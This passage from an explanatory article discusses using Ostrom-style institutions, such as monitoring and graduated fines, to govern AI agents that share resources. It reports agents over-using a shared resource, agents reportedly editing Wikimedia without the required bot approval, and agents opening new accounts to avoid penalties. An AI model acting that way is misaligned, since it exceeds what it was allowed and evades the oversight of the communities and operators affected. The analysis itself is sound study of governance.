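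The parts can work against each other. For instance, a firm might do well because its agents share computing time sensibly, while its managers give more work to whichever agent takes the most of it. Harré, drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, proposes using institutions to align the parts.

Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, and found that many communities had managed them successfully for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. The arrangements that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource, and rules that suited local conditions and that users had helped write. Users watched one another, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences.

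Penalties could change which agents spread, because people copy the agents that seem to do well. In the group of 64, a lone exploiter earns about 1.9 units a round more than it would by holding back. If the operator catches half of all offences, a fine of 4 units cancels the gain. If it catches one in ten, the fine must be about 20 units, or ten rounds of a restrained player's income. Good monitoring therefore allows mild penalties, which users are more likely to accept.

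Wikimedia already has such a rule. Bots may edit its projects if their operators declare them and get the community's approval. According to InternetUA, the agents that the foundation linked to OpenAI edited without this approval. Ostrom's villagers usually knew who was fishing and would meet the same people again the next season, but an agent that can open a new account after its first warning can avoid later penalties.

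Harré's proposal is theoretical and includes no experiment on AI agents. It also deals mainly with firms, which can dismiss an agent or change its instructions. A public website cannot do either to agents it doesn't own.
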